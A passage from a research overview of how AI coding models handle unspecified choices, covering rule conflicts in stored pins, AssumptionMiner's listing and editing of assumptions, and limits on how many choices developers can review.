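The failures of ordinary rules in Mitsui's experiments had a common cause. One general rule required an error for invalid input but didn't define "invalid". In a task that compares two lists, this left open whether lists of different lengths were invalid. In three of five attempts, the model treated them as valid and returned `False`.

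The same rule could also override another decision. One task is to compute octagonal numbers, given by *n*(3*n* − 2). A stored rule was to preserve the type of number supplied, so an input of 3.5 should give 3.5 × 8.5 = 29.75. Both models got this right when the number-type rule was the only one in the prompt, but with all twelve of Mitsui's rules, both treated 3.5 as invalid and raised an error. Removing the rule about invalid input solved the problem, while removing any one of the other ten didn't.

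Neither rule mentions the other, so the conflict is hard to find by reading. Mitsui asked both models five times each which existing rules conflicted with the rule about number types, and neither ever named the rule about invalid input. Running the function with 3.5 as input exposes the conflict immediately.

This suggests rerunning every stored pin whenever someone adds a rule, but Mitsui couldn't test how useful that would be. The octagonal case was one of only two damaged decisions in the rule store, and the same pair of rules damaged both. Even rules written to oppose the stored ones damaged only 3 of 51 decisions. Conflicts may be more common in real software, because each of Mitsui's tasks had one open choice and shared no code with the others. In the example PRD, a pin that requires the same random seed before every run would normally conflict with one that requires ten different projections.

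Mitsui supplied the relevant pin directly, so the experiment didn't test how well a system would recognise that a new requirement raises a question people have already answered. It also didn't measure how much work people would save by not answering the same question again.

### Listing choices alongside the code

Wu's AssumptionMiner lists choices after the model has made them. It prompts a model with the request and the finished code to list every decision the request didn't require, with at least one realistic alternative to each. The developer can see a program without answering questions first, and the list describes what the code does instead of what it might do.

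Wu compared the lists with reference lists generated by GPT-4o for the 180 tasks described earlier, so the best independent evidence comes from other models. A combination of two open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, reached an F1 of 0.816. For this score, an assumption counted as found if its category matched that of a reference entry. A statement that a list can't be empty could match an entry about negative numbers, because both concern input validation. F1 fell to 0.66 when the description also had to refer to the same decision.

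The combined method also keeps only one assumption per category. In the earlier program that finds two numbers with a given sum, Wu puts both the single-pair assumption and the empty-list result in the error-policy category, so the combined list could include only one of them.

To locate each choice in the code, AssumptionMiner searches for words from the choice's description, then uses the program's structure to narrow the match to a few lines. Wu counted the selected lines as correct if the lines they shared with a human-checked selection made up at least half of the two selections combined. The tool was correct for 56.9% of 109 choices and a plain keyword search for 60.6%, although the tool's selections overlapped more closely with the human-checked ones on average. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B selected the lines instead, it was correct for 64.2%.

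### Changing one choice afterwards

When a developer changes an assumption, AssumptionMiner asks the model to rewrite only the linked lines, with a few lines around them for context. Wu used GPT-4o to change one assumption in each of the 180 programs and compared this with three other methods. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes divided by the length of the longer program:

| Method | Average edit distance | Revised programs that compile |
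|---|---|---|
| Rewrite only the linked lines | 0.244 | 83.3% |
| Edit the whole program | 0.306 | 100% |
| Generate the program again | 0.549 | 100% |
| Rewrite the request and generate again | 0.574 | 100% |

Rewriting only the linked lines changed the least code but broke one program in six. Wu attributes most of these failures to necessary changes elsewhere in the program that weren't made. For programs this short, asking the model to edit the whole program seems better.

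Compiling is also a weak test, and Wu didn't check whether the revised programs behaved as requested. Suppose a developer replaces MD5 with bcrypt, a safer way to scramble passwords, and the tool updates only one of two linked functions:

```python
def scramble(password):
    return bcrypt.hashpw(password.encode(), bcrypt.gensalt())

def login(name, password):
    return scramble(password) == stored[name]
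```

MD5 always gives the same result for the same password, so the comparison in `login` used to work. But bcrypt adds new random data each time, so the two values no longer match. The program still compiles, but it rejects every correct password.

A similar problem can arise with the example PRD. Suppose the program creates one frozen projection matrix for all ten runs, and the author decides that training should change it. If the tool edits only the line that freezes the matrix, the second run will start with the matrix the first run trained. The ten runs are then no longer separate trials, although the program still prints a plausible average. A pin that compares each run's starting matrix with the original draw would catch this.

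### How many choices can a person review?

The two developers who checked the assumptions for Wu each spent about four hours on 111 of them, about two minutes per assumption. They also checked categories and line numbers, which an ordinary user wouldn't need to do. Wu's programs averaged 3.8 listed assumptions in about 11 lines of code. At those rates, a change of 1,465 lines, the median in the company projects described earlier, would contain about 500 assumptions and take 19 hours to review. Larger programs may have fewer choices per line, but even a tenth as many would make a long list of about 50.

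Developers seem to want some of these decisions brought to them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When instructions were ambiguous, 57% wanted the agent to pause, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents write. But 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. They might treat a long list of choices the same way.

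Reviewing a plan is quicker than reviewing code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some developers check an agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the agent will follow it. Pins can test that assumption, but only for the choices they cover.

A shorter list is easier to review but leaves out more. Fang and colleagues measured this with CONTRA, averaging the results over four models. After CONTRA checked which questions changed a program's behaviour, its list covered 50.2% of the benchmark's known gaps, but only 21.6% of the questions matched one. When it selected at most five questions per task, 45.4% of them matched a gap, but coverage fell to 38.0%.

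Each entry also needs enough detail for a person to judge it. A developer who reads only "uses a fixed projection" may not realise that there was an alternative. In Fang and colleagues' test on 40 small code changes, Claude Code's own reports gave an alternative for 7.1% of the decisions they mentioned, compared with 47.8% with the CONTRA plugin.

The early answers often improve results the most. In Lahiri and colleagues' experiment on MBPP, the first answer raised pass@1 by 22.5 percentage points, the second by 5.6 and the next three by about 3.2 each. Asking more questions can also reduce performance. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), a set-up with Claude Sonnet 5 had a lower pass@1 when the limit was ten questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) found that customer-service agents did best with a moderate limit, and suggests that too many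 questions fill the model's context with distractions.

No experiment has established how many choices people can settle well in one sitting. Until one does, the earlier comparison between asking a question and risking a wrong guess suggests settling in advance only the choices where a wrong guess would cause the most trouble, and listing the rest for the user to consult later.
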